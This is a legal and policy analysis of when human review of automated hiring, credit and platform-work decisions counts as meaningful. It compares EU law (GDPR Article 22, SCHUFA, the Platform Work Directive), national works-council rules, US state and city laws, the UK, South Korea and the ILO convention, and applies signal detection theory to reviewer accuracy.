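The Court of Justice has extended Article 22 to some cases where a person formally makes the final decision. In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor credit score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal almost every time.

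The Court was concerned that treating only the bank's refusal as the decision would leave a gap in protection. The agency would escape Article 22, and the customer would have to seek an explanation from a bank that did not know how the agency calculated the score. The Court also confirmed that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, so a decision can breach it even if the person does not object.

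A company that tests job applicants and sells the scores to many employers is in much the same position as SCHUFA. With most CV rankers, however, the vendor processes data on the employer's behalf, and the employer is responsible for both the score and the rejection. The ruling does not directly cover that arrangement, but its reasoning fits. It would be odd if an employer could avoid Article 22 by moving the scoring in-house. It is still unclear whether a recruiter who follows the score in 80% of cases "draws strongly" on it.

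In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, February 2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract worth ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that people subject to such automated decisions can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A complex formula is not enough, because the customer could not use it to contest the result. Explaining how far different personal data would have changed the outcome may be enough. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

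An applicant might find it useful to learn that she would have scored 61 instead of 41 if her CV had given an end date for her last job, because she could easily add the date. But the GDPR guarantees this kind of explanation only for decisions under Article 22, so an employer that can point to a human decision-maker has grounds to refuse it.

### One rejection handled in three ways

Suppose 600 people apply to the insurer, the cut-off is 50, and 550 applicants fall below it, including the woman who scored 41.

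In one version, the software sends her a rejection within minutes, which meets all the conditions for Article 22 to apply. Reading 550 CVs at three minutes each would take about 27 hours, which is feasible, so the argument that automation is necessary is weak. If she gave no valid consent and no national law authorises the practice, the rejection is unlawful. Weekly checks of a sample of rejected CVs might satisfy the AI Act, but they would not make the rejection lawful unless her CV was in the sample and somebody read it before the e-mail went out.

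In another version, a recruiter opens a screen listing the 550 names, clicks "approve all", and finishes in ninety seconds. The insurer can now tell the applicant that a person decided. If she accepts that, the insurer no longer needs an exception, and she loses the rights to human intervention and to contest the decision, along with the guaranteed explanation. Under the Working Party's test, her rejection is just as automated as before, and *SCHUFA* supports that conclusion.

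Finally, the recruiter might spend those 27 hours reading the CVs, notice that the applicant's last job is just missing an end date, and either move her up or reject her for some other reason. The insurer has then done what the law is meant to encourage. But Article 22 doesn't cover this decision, so if the recruiter still makes a mistake, the applicant has no right under that article to have it reviewed.

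The ranking tool will be high-risk under the AI Act in all three versions, so adding a reviewer does not reduce the employer's duties under that law, but it can remove those under Article 22 of the GDPR. This gives employers a reason to add one, and a nominal review takes ninety seconds rather than 27 hours. The employer risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, but only if somebody discovers that the review was nominal. The applicant receives the same e-mail in every version. If she asks whether an automated decision was involved, an insurer that believes its own paperwork will answer no. The time stamps would show otherwise, but she does not have them. Article 86 of the AI Act, which also applies where a person took part in the decision, will help a little once it covers these tools.

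### Where the rewording of Article 22 stands

Article 22 may soon change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a second part of the Digital Omnibus, which would amend the GDPR. Article 22 now gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions. The amended version would instead state that such decisions are allowed in three situations. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that this gives up a prohibition with limited exceptions, and AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, also saw a move away from a general ban.

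This part of the criticism seems somewhat overstated, since the three situations are the existing exceptions and everything else would remain unlawful. The more important change is that, under the Commission's text, an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The insurer would no longer have to explain why nobody could spend 27 hours reading CVs. It would still have to show that the decision was necessary in some other sense, but it is unclear what that sense would be.

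*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on netzpolitik.org, reports that Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec of the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposal to past disputes. They concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position when drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts for suspected fraud, because it could have argued that automated detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though staff could have done the work. The Commission also wants to let companies resist access requests made for purposes other than data protection, such as gathering evidence for an employment dispute. For a worker who suspects that nobody reviewed a decision, this could do more damage than the new Article 22, because an access request is often the only way to find out.

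The member states have opposed the Commission's proposed structure for Article 22. The Council of the EU's April *Explanatory note accompanying the Presidency compromise text* (2026) describes a version that keeps the prohibition with limited exemptions. But the accompanying recital states that an automated decision can count as necessary even if a non-automated process could also have produced it. Much of the Commission's easing would therefore survive, though only in a recital, which courts can use to interpret the article. According to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*, the May text also kept employment out of a new exemption from the duty to inform people when their data is processed.

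The *Joint Business Statement* (2026) from business federations called the Council's text of 18 June "unacceptable" because it had moved away from simplification, although that complaint covered the whole package. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, a netzpolitik.org article, reports that the Council agreed its negotiating position in October, with Germany, Austria and Estonia voting against. The European Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and the two can't negotiate until it does. The current Article 22 applies in full until those negotiations finish.

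### What the Platform Work Directive requires

Directive (EU) 2024/2831, the Platform Work Directive, covers companies that organise people's work through an app or website with the help of automated monitoring or decision-making. These include delivery and ride-hailing firms and, as Human Rights Watch's *EU* (2026) notes, platforms for cleaning, care work and translation. The directive's main oversight rules protect self-employed people as well as employees. They apply to decisions that an automated system takes *or supports*, so a platform cannot avoid them by having a person nominally approve each decision.

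Article 10 requires platforms to employ enough people to oversee the effects of individual decisions. Those people must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the power to override the system. The directive also protects them from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this job. This protection matters because a reviewer who keeps reinstating couriers may well annoy a manager whose targets depend on the system. The AI Act has no equivalent. At least every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect working conditions and equal treatment, involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them the findings. If the evaluation reveals a high risk of discrimination or a breach of someone's rights, the platform must take steps to prevent such decisions in future, which can mean changing or abandoning the system.

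Under Article 10(5) of the Platform Work Directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account or contract, or any decision that causes equivalent harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for consent or contractual necessity. But it doesn't define what it means for a human being to "take" a decision, so a platform could still try to argue that a hurried click is enough. The decisions it lists don't include rejecting someone who applies to join the platform.

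Under Article 11, a worker's rights do not depend on showing that the decision was automated, so a platform gains less by having a person hurriedly approve it. If software flags a courier for fraud and the platform suspends his account, it must give him written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. He can talk to a contact person who has the competence and authority to discuss the facts, and he or his representative can request a review. The platform must give a precise, reasoned reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it, also within two weeks at most, or offer adequate compensation if correction is no longer possible.

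Two weeks without income is still a long time for someone who lives on daily earnings, and the directive does not require the platform to lift the suspension in the meantime. But the courier has a specified way to challenge the suspension and must receive a reasoned reply by a deadline. An employee of the insurer has no comparable right under EU law if his manager relies on a score.

### Most member states missed the deadline

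Member states had to write the directive into national law by 2 December 2026. In late October, Legal 500's *Implementation Of The EU Platform Workers Directive* (2026) reported that none had fully done so. Human Rights Watch counted three by late November: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Lithuania also just met the deadline, according to 444's *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (2026), which relies on EUobserver's reporting. About ten other countries had completed consultations or published plans by then. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the directive. Eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft by late November.

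Poland's labour ministry published an advanced draft bill on 6 August 2026 that goes beyond the minimum, according to Legal 500. It would let the labour inspectorate reclassify a supposedly self-employed worker as an employee, at the worker's request or after its own inspection, and would extend the presumption of employment to intermediaries. These rules concern employment status, where governments have the most freedom and disagree most. The national bills may vary less on human review, because Articles 10 and 11 already specify who must act and by when.

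The delay matters because a directive is addressed to governments. A courier in Germany cannot normally sue a private platform for breaching Article 11 until Germany has a law that implements it, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible. The courier can still rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, but the problems of proof remain. The Commission can start infringement proceedings, and the Court of Justice can eventually impose fines. Europinione's *Quattro paesi ue hanno implementato legge per proteggere lavoratori piattaforma* (2026) reports that Silvia Rainone of the European Trade Union Institute did not find the delay especially dramatic in countries with recent or coming elections, such as Denmark, Hungary and Spain. She was more worried about Czechia, where she saw a serious risk that the government would use the directive to weaken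 labour law in other sectors.

### What works councils can demand in Germany and France

National labour law gives some workers a collective say over workplace software, whether or not it uses AI. In Germany, employees in workplaces with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Under section 87 of the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technical devices that monitor employees' behaviour or performance. The Federal Labour Court applies this to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee with an impartial chair decides.

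This gives the council bargaining power over the software that counts claims closed per week. It can insist that a manager discuss a low figure with the employee before using it, or that nobody base a warning on the figure alone. Section 87 does not protect outside applicants in the same way, but a CV ranker can fall within the rule because it usually records what the recruiters do. The council could then demand that the insurer not use recruiters' override rates against them.

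The employer needs the council's consent for guidelines on whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, and since 2021 the Act has stated that this includes guidelines drawn up with the help of AI. A fixed cut-off score of 50 could well count as such a guideline. In companies with more than 20 employees, the employer must also seek consent for each hire and show the council the applications, including those of rejected candidates, so the council may see CVs that the recruiter never opened. It can refuse consent only on grounds listed in the Act. When the council has to assess an AI system, the law treats outside expertise as necessary, so the council doesn't first have to argue that it needs an expert at the employer's cost.

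German employers must hear the works council before every dismissal, and a dismissal without that hearing is void. The notice must also be signed on paper, so software can recommend a dismissal but cannot legally complete one. These rules do not ensure that the manager who signs has questioned the software's recommendation.

The French counterpart, the social and economic committee, has wide rights to information and consultation, but its opinion does not bind the employer. In companies with at least 50 employees, the employer must consult it before introducing new technology or means of monitoring staff, and must inform it in advance about recruitment methods. The committee can bring in an expert on new technology, and the employer pays 80% of the cost. Skipping the consultation can halt a project. In February 2025 a court in Nanterre suspended an employer's roll-out of AI tools because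 the company had begun using them in a pilot before the committee had given its opinion.

French law also requires employers to tell applicants about recruitment methods before using them, so applicants in France already have a right to much of the notice that the AI Act will later require across the EU. Before dismissing someone, a French employer must invite the employee to a meeting, give the reasons and listen to the response. This meeting directly serves one purpose of oversight, protecting the employee's dignity, however accurate the software is.

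Agreements between employers and works councils cannot lower the GDPR's standards. In *K GmbH* (C-65/23), a German case from December 2024 about moving staff data to new personnel software, the Court of Justice held that such agreements must respect the regulation's basic principles and that courts can review them fully. Collective rights also leave large gaps, because many small firms have no works council and job applicants cannot vote for its members where one exists.

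### The planned Quality Jobs Act

The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that could extend some of the platform rules to ordinary workplaces. It would cover algorithmic management and AI at work, along with health and safety, subcontracting, fair digital and green transitions, and enforcement. According to Angene (2026), in *The EU Quality Jobs Act*, it was still unclear in August 2026 whether the Act would be one directive or several. A second consultation of unions and employers ended on 28 September.

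Unions want binding EU rules on algorithmic management. ETUC (2026) called for legislation in its reply to the first consultation, and its *2026 test year for Commission as Work Programme paves way for action* asked for a directive based on the "human-in-control" principle, which ETUC had so far secured only in the voluntary agreement of 2020. Social Europe's *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* proposes risk assessments, independent human review and employer responsibility for software bought from vendors. It also argues for collective bargaining over the design of systems, because workers who hear about a tool shortly before it is installed have no real influence. It cites an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains.

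Employers' organisations have generally opposed further legislation, arguing that the GDPR, the AI Act and safety-at-work rules already apply. This is a fair point for a CV ranker, at least once the AI Act's duties begin. The argument is much weaker for a rota program that follows fixed rules and whose output a supervisor formally approves. The program is probably not AI under the AI Act, and if the supervisor's approval involves any real judgement, Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply either. If the company has a works council, it might be able to intervene.

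The European Parliament largely sided with the unions on the need for legislation. In its resolution of 17 December 2025, *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, it asked the Commission to propose a directive requiring people, not software, to take decisions such as hiring, dismissal and changes to pay. Such a rule would go further than the AI Act, but it would need a test for whether a person has really made the decision. Without one, employers could comply with the same ninety-second click. At a conference in October, Parliament's Socialist group demanded enforceable minimum standards rather than voluntary guidelines, according to its *S&D Conference on Quality Jobs*.

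The Commission has committed to responding with a legislative act, subject to the consultation, but Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* found its intentions vague. Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for social rights, hoped the proposal would be adopted in early December 2026, according to Social Europe. The Commission does not appear to have published it by 5 December. The Platform Work Directive took five years to go from the Commission's proposal in December 2021 to the deadline for member states to implement it in December 2026. At the same pace, rules on algorithmic management proposed in December 2026 would apply to ordinary employers from about the end of 2031.

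## How laws outside the EU define sufficient human involvement

The GDPR leaves regulators and courts to work out when a person has really made a decision. California, Colorado and New York City have written their own tests into laws or regulations, and the United Kingdom has added the phrase "meaningful human involvement" to its version of the GDPR. In California and the UK, an employer that involves people enough is exempt from the special rules on automated decisions. But Colorado's rules usually apply even if a recruiter makes the decision, and a rejected applicant can ask for human review afterwards.

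### California's three-part test

California's privacy regulations cover automated technology that businesses use for "significant decisions" about people. The definition, quoted by PYMNTS, includes providing or denying job opportunities, contracting work and compensation. Businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply, according to Foley's *California Privacy Protection Agency Approves Draft Regulations* (2025). Most small firms are exempt because the underlying privacy law applies only to for-profit businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $27 million.

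California's rules cover a tool only if it replaces or "substantially" replaces human decision-making. Faegre Drinker's *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology* explains that a tool "substantially" replaces it when a business uses the output to make a decision "without human involvement". Human involvement counts only if the reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other information relevant to the decision, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

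These conditions resemble the knowledge and causal power that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. The regulations have no equivalent of the other two conditions, self-control and fitting intentions. A recruiter who reads each CV beside its score at the end of a ten-hour day is legally involved, even if they follow the score every time.

In an earlier draft from March 2024, the California Privacy Protection Agency (2024) proposed to also cover technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decision-making, which would have included many tools that only advise a recruiter. When businesses later objected that even the narrower definition was too broad, the agency answered that the definition targets use without human involvement, which it considers higher-risk. This answer holds only if a reviewer who meets the three conditions lowers the risk, which is an empirical question.

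If the rules apply, the employer must notify people before using the tool, let them opt out, and tell them on request how it used the tool in their case. An employer can refuse a job applicant's opt-out if it uses the tool only to assess how well the applicant would do the job, and the tool works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. It can also refuse if it lets the applicant appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The agency and the state's attorney general enforce these rules, and applicants can't sue under them. Separate state civil rights regulations also cover tools that merely help a person decide, so an employer that avoids the privacy rules is still subject to discrimination law.

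### New York City and the weight of a score

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers tools whose scores, recommendations or rankings "substantially assist or replace" discretion in hiring and promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection defines that phrase as an employer relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other single criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached from other factors, including a person's judgement.

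An employer that gives the score and the interview equal weight is therefore not covered by the law, whether or not the interviewer has any training or authority. Few recruiters could say whether a score counted for 45% or 55% of their decision. The employer judges this itself and doesn't have to publish its conclusion, so someone who finds no audit on a company's website cannot tell whether the company is breaking the law or has concluded that the law doesn't apply.

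Employers that use a covered tool must have an independent auditor test it for bias no more than a year before using it. The auditor compares selection rates or scores by sex and by race or ethnicity, and the employer publishes a summary. The employer must also give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, but the department's rules do not require the employer to provide one. Rejected applicants do not gain a right to human review either. The department can impose civil penalties of up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

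### Colorado's replacement law

Colorado passed a much broader AI law in 2024, with a duty of reasonable care for developers and users of high-risk systems, but it never took effect. Lowenstein's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) recounts how the state postponed the start date from February to June 2026 and then replaced the law. Governor Jared Polis signed the new law on 14 May 2026, and it applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. According to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law drops many procedural duties, including impact assessments.

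The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a consequential decision, meaning that the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The act covers decisions about hiring and pay where there is or may be an employer-employee relationship. It excludes routine scheduling and workflow management unless they materially influence decisions such as selection or pay. Software that only assigns claim files would therefore usually fall outside Colorado's act, whereas California's regulations also cover the allocation of work to employees. Insurers are partly exempt for their insurance business, but not for hiring.

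ZwillGen notes that Colorado, unlike California, has no blanket exclusion for decisions that a person reviews. An employer might still argue that the tool had no material influence if someone examined every output with its inputs and reached an independent judgement. A recruiter who uses a ranking to decide whose application to read first would find that argument hard to make.

An employer that rejects an applicant with the help of a covered tool must, within 30 days, describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language, even if she does not ask. She can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a person reconsider the decision. For example, if the software missed the end date of her last job, she can have the date corrected, but the act gives her no right to have the score corrected.

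Colorado's act defines "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained for the review and have the authority to approve, modify or override the decision. They must consider the available, relevant primary evidence, which in a hiring case would mean the CV or the recorded answers. They need enough information to understand the tool's intended use, limitations, types of input and main factors. They must also "not default to the system output". This goes further than Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires only that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias.

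The main weakness is that employers must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", a phrase the act does not define. The state attorney general must adopt rules on these rights by 1 January 2027 and published a draft on 11 August. Byte Back (2026) reports that the draft includes detailed standards for material influence and for human review. Ogletree (2026) reports that it stresses the reviewer's independence and power to override. The Colorado Attorney General's Office's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) set a public hearing for 26 October.

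Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, the office must usually give an employer 60 days to fix a violation before suing, if a fix is possible and the employer did not break the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would take 0.4 of a full-time post. With so little staff time, the office would have to be very selective about which human reviews to examine. Employers must keep evidence of compliance for three years, so the office would have records to check. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for keeping logs.

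### Illinois and the federal challenge to state laws

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibits employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal or working conditions. It also prohibits them from using postcodes as a stand-in for characteristics such as race, and requires them to give notice that they use AI for these purposes. The amendment contains no test of human involvement, so employers cannot avoid it by adding a human reviewer. It also gives nobody a right to human review.

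Enforcement is stronger in Illinois than in Colorado. People can bring a discrimination charge to the Illinois Department of Human Rights and may eventually sue. An older Illinois law on video interviews does distinguish cases by human involvement. Employers that rely solely on AI analysis of a recording to choose whom to interview in person must collect and report data on applicants' race and ethnicity.

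The federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI, with limited success so far. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Department of Justice to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress does not appear to have passed a statute overriding these employment rules by early December 2026. Still, Goodwin counts the administration's efforts among the reasons Colorado's legislators reconsidered their 2024 act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warns that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company x.AI could delay the replacement too.

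### The United Kingdom's meaningful involvement test

The UK kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten Article 22. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025) defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This part of the act has been fully in force since 5 February 2026. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling.

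British employers no longer need one of the EU's narrow exceptions to reject applicants automatically, unless the decision uses sensitive data such as health information. They need an ordinary legal basis for using the data, and they must still inform the applicant about the decision and provide the safeguards in the EU's Article 22(3), such as human intervention. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, tells applicants in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026) that software may lawfully reject them before a recruiter sees their application if those safeguards are in place.

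According to the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a draft on automated decision-making, the person involved should assess every decision early enough to affect the outcome. They should be able to influence the decision and have the authority to alter it, understand the system's logic and limits, and take the relevant data into account. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions receive no human involvement. Helping to design the system is not enough either.

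The draft's workplace examples are fairly easy. If an attendance system flags someone as repeatedly late and an HR manager reviews the data before issuing a warning, the manager is meaningfully involved. If software sets a factory worker's pay for each shift from predictions about productivity and nobody reviews the result, the decision is solely automated. Like the EU guidelines, the draft sets no minimum time for review, so it leaves unclear whether a manager who glances at the data and always issues the warning is meaningfully involved.

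Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* (2026) reported that the ICO planned to finish the guidance in the summer. In November, Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* still described the regulator's guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code, which courts will have to take into account, is not expected before 2027. Ministers can also change the test, with Parliament's approval, by making regulations that specify cases that do or do not count as meaningful involvement. Breaching the safeguards can cost an employer up to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

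### South Korea's two laws

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, is closer to the EU's AI Act. It classifies AI as "high-impact" when people use it for judgements that significantly affect individual rights, and gives recruitment as an example. Businesses that supply such AI must manage its risks, arrange for people to manage and supervise it, and be able to explain its results and main criteria as far as technically feasible. The act does not specify how closely those people must examine each result.

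It also places most duties on businesses that develop AI or offer products and services built on it. An employer that buys a ranking tool for its own hiring looks more like a "user" under the act's definitions, and the applicant is an "affected person" with few enforceable rights. The Ministry of Science and ICT can investigate and order corrections. Ignoring an order can lead to a fine of up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000), though the government promised to wait at least a year before imposing fines.

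The Personal Information Protection Act may help an applicant more. Since March 2024, it has let people ask for an explanation of a decision that a fully automated system makes about them. They can also refuse such a decision if it significantly affects their rights or duties, and the organisation must then normally set it aside or have a person process it again. The right to refuse does not apply if the organisation relied on consent, legal authority or a contract. As under the GDPR, the protection does not apply if a person was involved enough that the decision was not fully automated.

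### The international convention on platform work

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN's labour agency, adopted Convention No. 193 on platform work on 12 June 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) calls it the first global treaty to set binding labour standards for gig work. The vote was 406 to 8 with 38 abstentions, and the United States voted against, according to Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* (2026). The convention binds only countries that ratify it, which must then put it into national law.

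According to Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?*, the convention requires that workers be able to request a written explanation when an automated decision has a significant adverse outcome. For decisions such as non-payment, suspension, deactivation or termination, they must also be able to request a review with "appropriate human involvement". This is weaker than the EU's Platform Work Directive, because a person need only get involved after the decision. The convention leaves each country to decide what is "appropriate". Bot Populi criticises it for not requiring platforms to disclose what role people play in supposedly automated processes. A courier could therefore have a right to human review without learning whether a person was involved in the original decision.

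### One ranked list under each law

Suppose the insurer's recruiter opens an AI-ranked list of 300 applicants, reads the top 20 applications and rejects the other 280 unread. The table assumes that the insurer is large enough for each law to apply, that the applicants live in the area it covers, and that the California and Colorado rules have taken effect.

| Law | Do its rules cover the 280 rejections? | What those applicants can demand | What the text leaves uncertain |
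|---|---|---|---|
| California privacy regulations | Almost certainly | Notice, information about the tool's use, sometimes an opt-out | How brief a human review may be |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Very probably | Advance notice and a published bias audit, but no human review | How to weigh the ranking if the recruiter also used other filters |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Yes | Explanation, data correction, human review | When review is "commercially reasonable" |
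| Illinois Human Rights Act | Yes, whoever decided | Notice, and a remedy if the tool discriminates | Whether the duty to notify "employees" includes outside applicants |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D | Yes, on the ICO's reading | Information, a chance to respond, human intervention, a way to contest | What the final guidance and any new regulations will require |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Probably, but mainly the supplier's duties | Little from the employer directly | Whether the employer is only a "user" |
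| South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act | Probably | Explanation, and sometimes refusal or human reprocessing | Whether approving the list makes the decision less than fully automated |
| ILO Convention No. 193 | No, because this is not platform work | Nothing | Little in this case |

The UK answer has the most direct support. In a case study in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a manager sees applicants marked red, amber or green, concentrates on the green ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats these rejections as solely automated, although the manager was trained to review all the scores. The insurer's recruiter did not even glance at the 280 applications. The ICO accepts that software applying a simple rule set by a person may not be making its own decision. The insurer could try to argue that "read the top 20" was such a rule, but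 the software had to evaluate the applicants to decide who was in the top 20.

California's wording leads to the same result. The recruiter may have looked at the order of the names, but did not analyse the CVs, which were plainly relevant. The answer would be much less certain if the recruiter had spent ten seconds on each of the 280 CVs, or about 47 minutes in total. The insurer could then say that a trained person with full authority had reviewed the output and the other information, and an investigator would have to show that ten seconds was too short for any analysis. The UK test raises the same difficulty.

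The ranking was the only factor in the 280 rejections, which fits the first branch of New York City's definition. If the recruiter had first removed everyone without a work permit, the ranking would still have outweighed the permit check for the remaining candidates, because all of them would have passed it.

Colorado's law probably also covers the 20 applicants whose applications the recruiter read, because their high ranking got them read and may have influenced the recruiter's opinion of them. In the UK, the decisions about those 20 would fall outside the special rules in Articles 22A to 22D if the recruiter weighed up each application properly. An applicant who placed 15th and was then turned down may therefore be able to ask for a fresh human review in Colorado, but would have no right to one under those UK rules.

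In Colorado, the time the review would take depends on how many people ask for it. At three minutes each, rereading all 280 applications would take 14 hours, and rereading ten would take half an hour. An insurer would struggle to argue that half an hour is commercially unreasonable, but a company with 50,000 rejected applicants might have a better argument.

Under Illinois law, the insurer could be liable if the ranking pushed older applicants down the list, even if the recruiter had read all 300 applications carefully. If the ranking had no discriminatory effect, the insurer could leave the 280 applications unread without breaching the AI amendment, provided it gave the required notice.

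A right to contest is also harder to use against a ranking than against a pass-or-fail check. The ICO's *Automated decision-making and profiling for recruitment and selection*, an older draft now under review, describes a firm that uses software to remove applicants who miss the minimum criteria. With 20,000 applications and 99.9% accuracy, the software would probably remove about 20 suitable people. Because the firm tells applicants what the software checks for, someone who meets the criteria can recognise the mistake and object. An applicant ranked 21st out of 300 cannot recognise a mistake this way, because her position depends on 299 applications she has never seen.

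## What theory predicts about human reviewers

The legal tests cover whether a reviewer had the authority, information and time to disagree with the software, but not whether that reviewer would notice a wrong rejection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, approach this question through signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study judgements made on imperfect evidence. They treat oversight as a detection task, in which the overseer must tell the system's wrong outputs from its right ones.

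### Sensitivity and threshold

A recruiter who reads a rejected CV forms an impression of how likely it is that the software was wrong. Wrong rejections look more suspicious than right ones on average, but the two overlap, because a good claims handler may write a dull CV and a poor one an impressive CV. Sensitivity is how well the recruiter can tell wrong rejections from right ones. The threshold is how suspicious a file must look before the recruiter reverses the rejection. Langer, Baum and Schlicker call the tendency to report errors on a given set of evidence "response bias".

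A recruiter with good sensitivity can still reverse almost nothing, for instance because their manager dislikes overrides, while another may reverse many decisions without being able to tell a good applicant from a bad one.

### Two reviewers with the same 750 files

Suppose 1,000 people apply to the insurer and 200 of them are qualified. The AI advances 250 applicants, of whom 150 are qualified, and rejects 750, of whom 50 are qualified. Reviewer A reads the rejected files and reverses 40% of the wrong rejections and 5% of the right ones. Reviewer B reverses 10% of the rejections at random, perhaps to avoid seeming to approve whatever the AI decides.

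| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rejections reversed (out of 50) | 20 | 5 |
| Right rejections reversed (out of 700) | 35 | 70 |
| Total overrides | 55 | 75 |
| Share of overrides that were correct | 36% | 7% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | about 1.4 | 0 |

B overrides more often than A and is far worse, so an override rate alone proves nothing about the quality of oversight.

The usual measure of sensitivity, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), compares the two reversal rates:

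d′ = z(share of wrong rejections reversed) − z(share of right rejections reversed)

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal bell curve, in standard deviations. For A, z(0.40) is −0.25 and z(0.05) is −1.64, so d′ is about 1.4. B reverses 10% of each group, so the two terms are equal and d′ is 0, as one would expect from someone who never opened the files. The measure assumes that suspicion follows a bell curve of the same width for right and wrong rejections, which may not be true for real files.

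Counting correct decisions would not solve the problem either, because it would rank someone who reads nothing above Reviewer A. Reviewer A handles 685 of the 750 files correctly, or 91%. Someone who approves every rejection unread gets 700 right, or 93%, but helps none of the 50 qualified applicants. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science warns that simple accuracy measures often confuse sensitivity with response bias.

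Suppose the insurer wants A to recover 40 of the 50 qualified applicants instead of 20. If it just tells A to be more critical, A's threshold falls but sensitivity stays at 1.4, so A will also reverse about 204 right rejections. If the insurer instead raises A's sensitivity to 2.5, A can recover the same 40 while reversing only 35. This is a reason to doubt how much warnings about automation bias can achieve, since a warning may only make reviewers more suspicious of every file.

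### What should raise sensitivity

Reviewers should do better when they have information that the software lacked, for example because they phoned the applicant about a missing end date. A recruiter who sees only the CV and the score can still add something by reading the CV more intelligently, but will often miss what the software missed.

The time spent on each file affects how much of this evidence a reviewer can gather. Reviewing 750 files takes 37.5 hours at three minutes each, but just over four hours at 20 seconds each. In 20 seconds, a recruiter can take in the score and a few job titles, most of which the software has already used. If rushing cut A's sensitivity to 0.5 (an invented figure) and A still reversed 5% of the correct rejections, A would recover about six qualified applicants instead of 20.

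But careful review uses up most of the time the software was supposed to save, since reading all 1,000 applications without any AI would take 50 hours. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026) makes this objection to police use of general-purpose AI, arguing that oversight is workable when a tool produces a discrete score on a well-defined task, but that checking a fluent written analysis means repeating the work. A recruiter who receives a chatbot's summary of someone's performance reviews has the same problem.

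An employer could save time by choosing which files to read. At three minutes each, 80 files would take four hours. If half of the 50 wrong rejections were among the 80 highest-scoring rejected applicants, A would recover ten people at the same 40% rate. Some of the 80 should still come from the bottom of the list, where garbled transcripts end up. This would be a sensible use of four hours, but under the interpretation in the ICO's draft guidance, the other 670 rejections would be solely automated.

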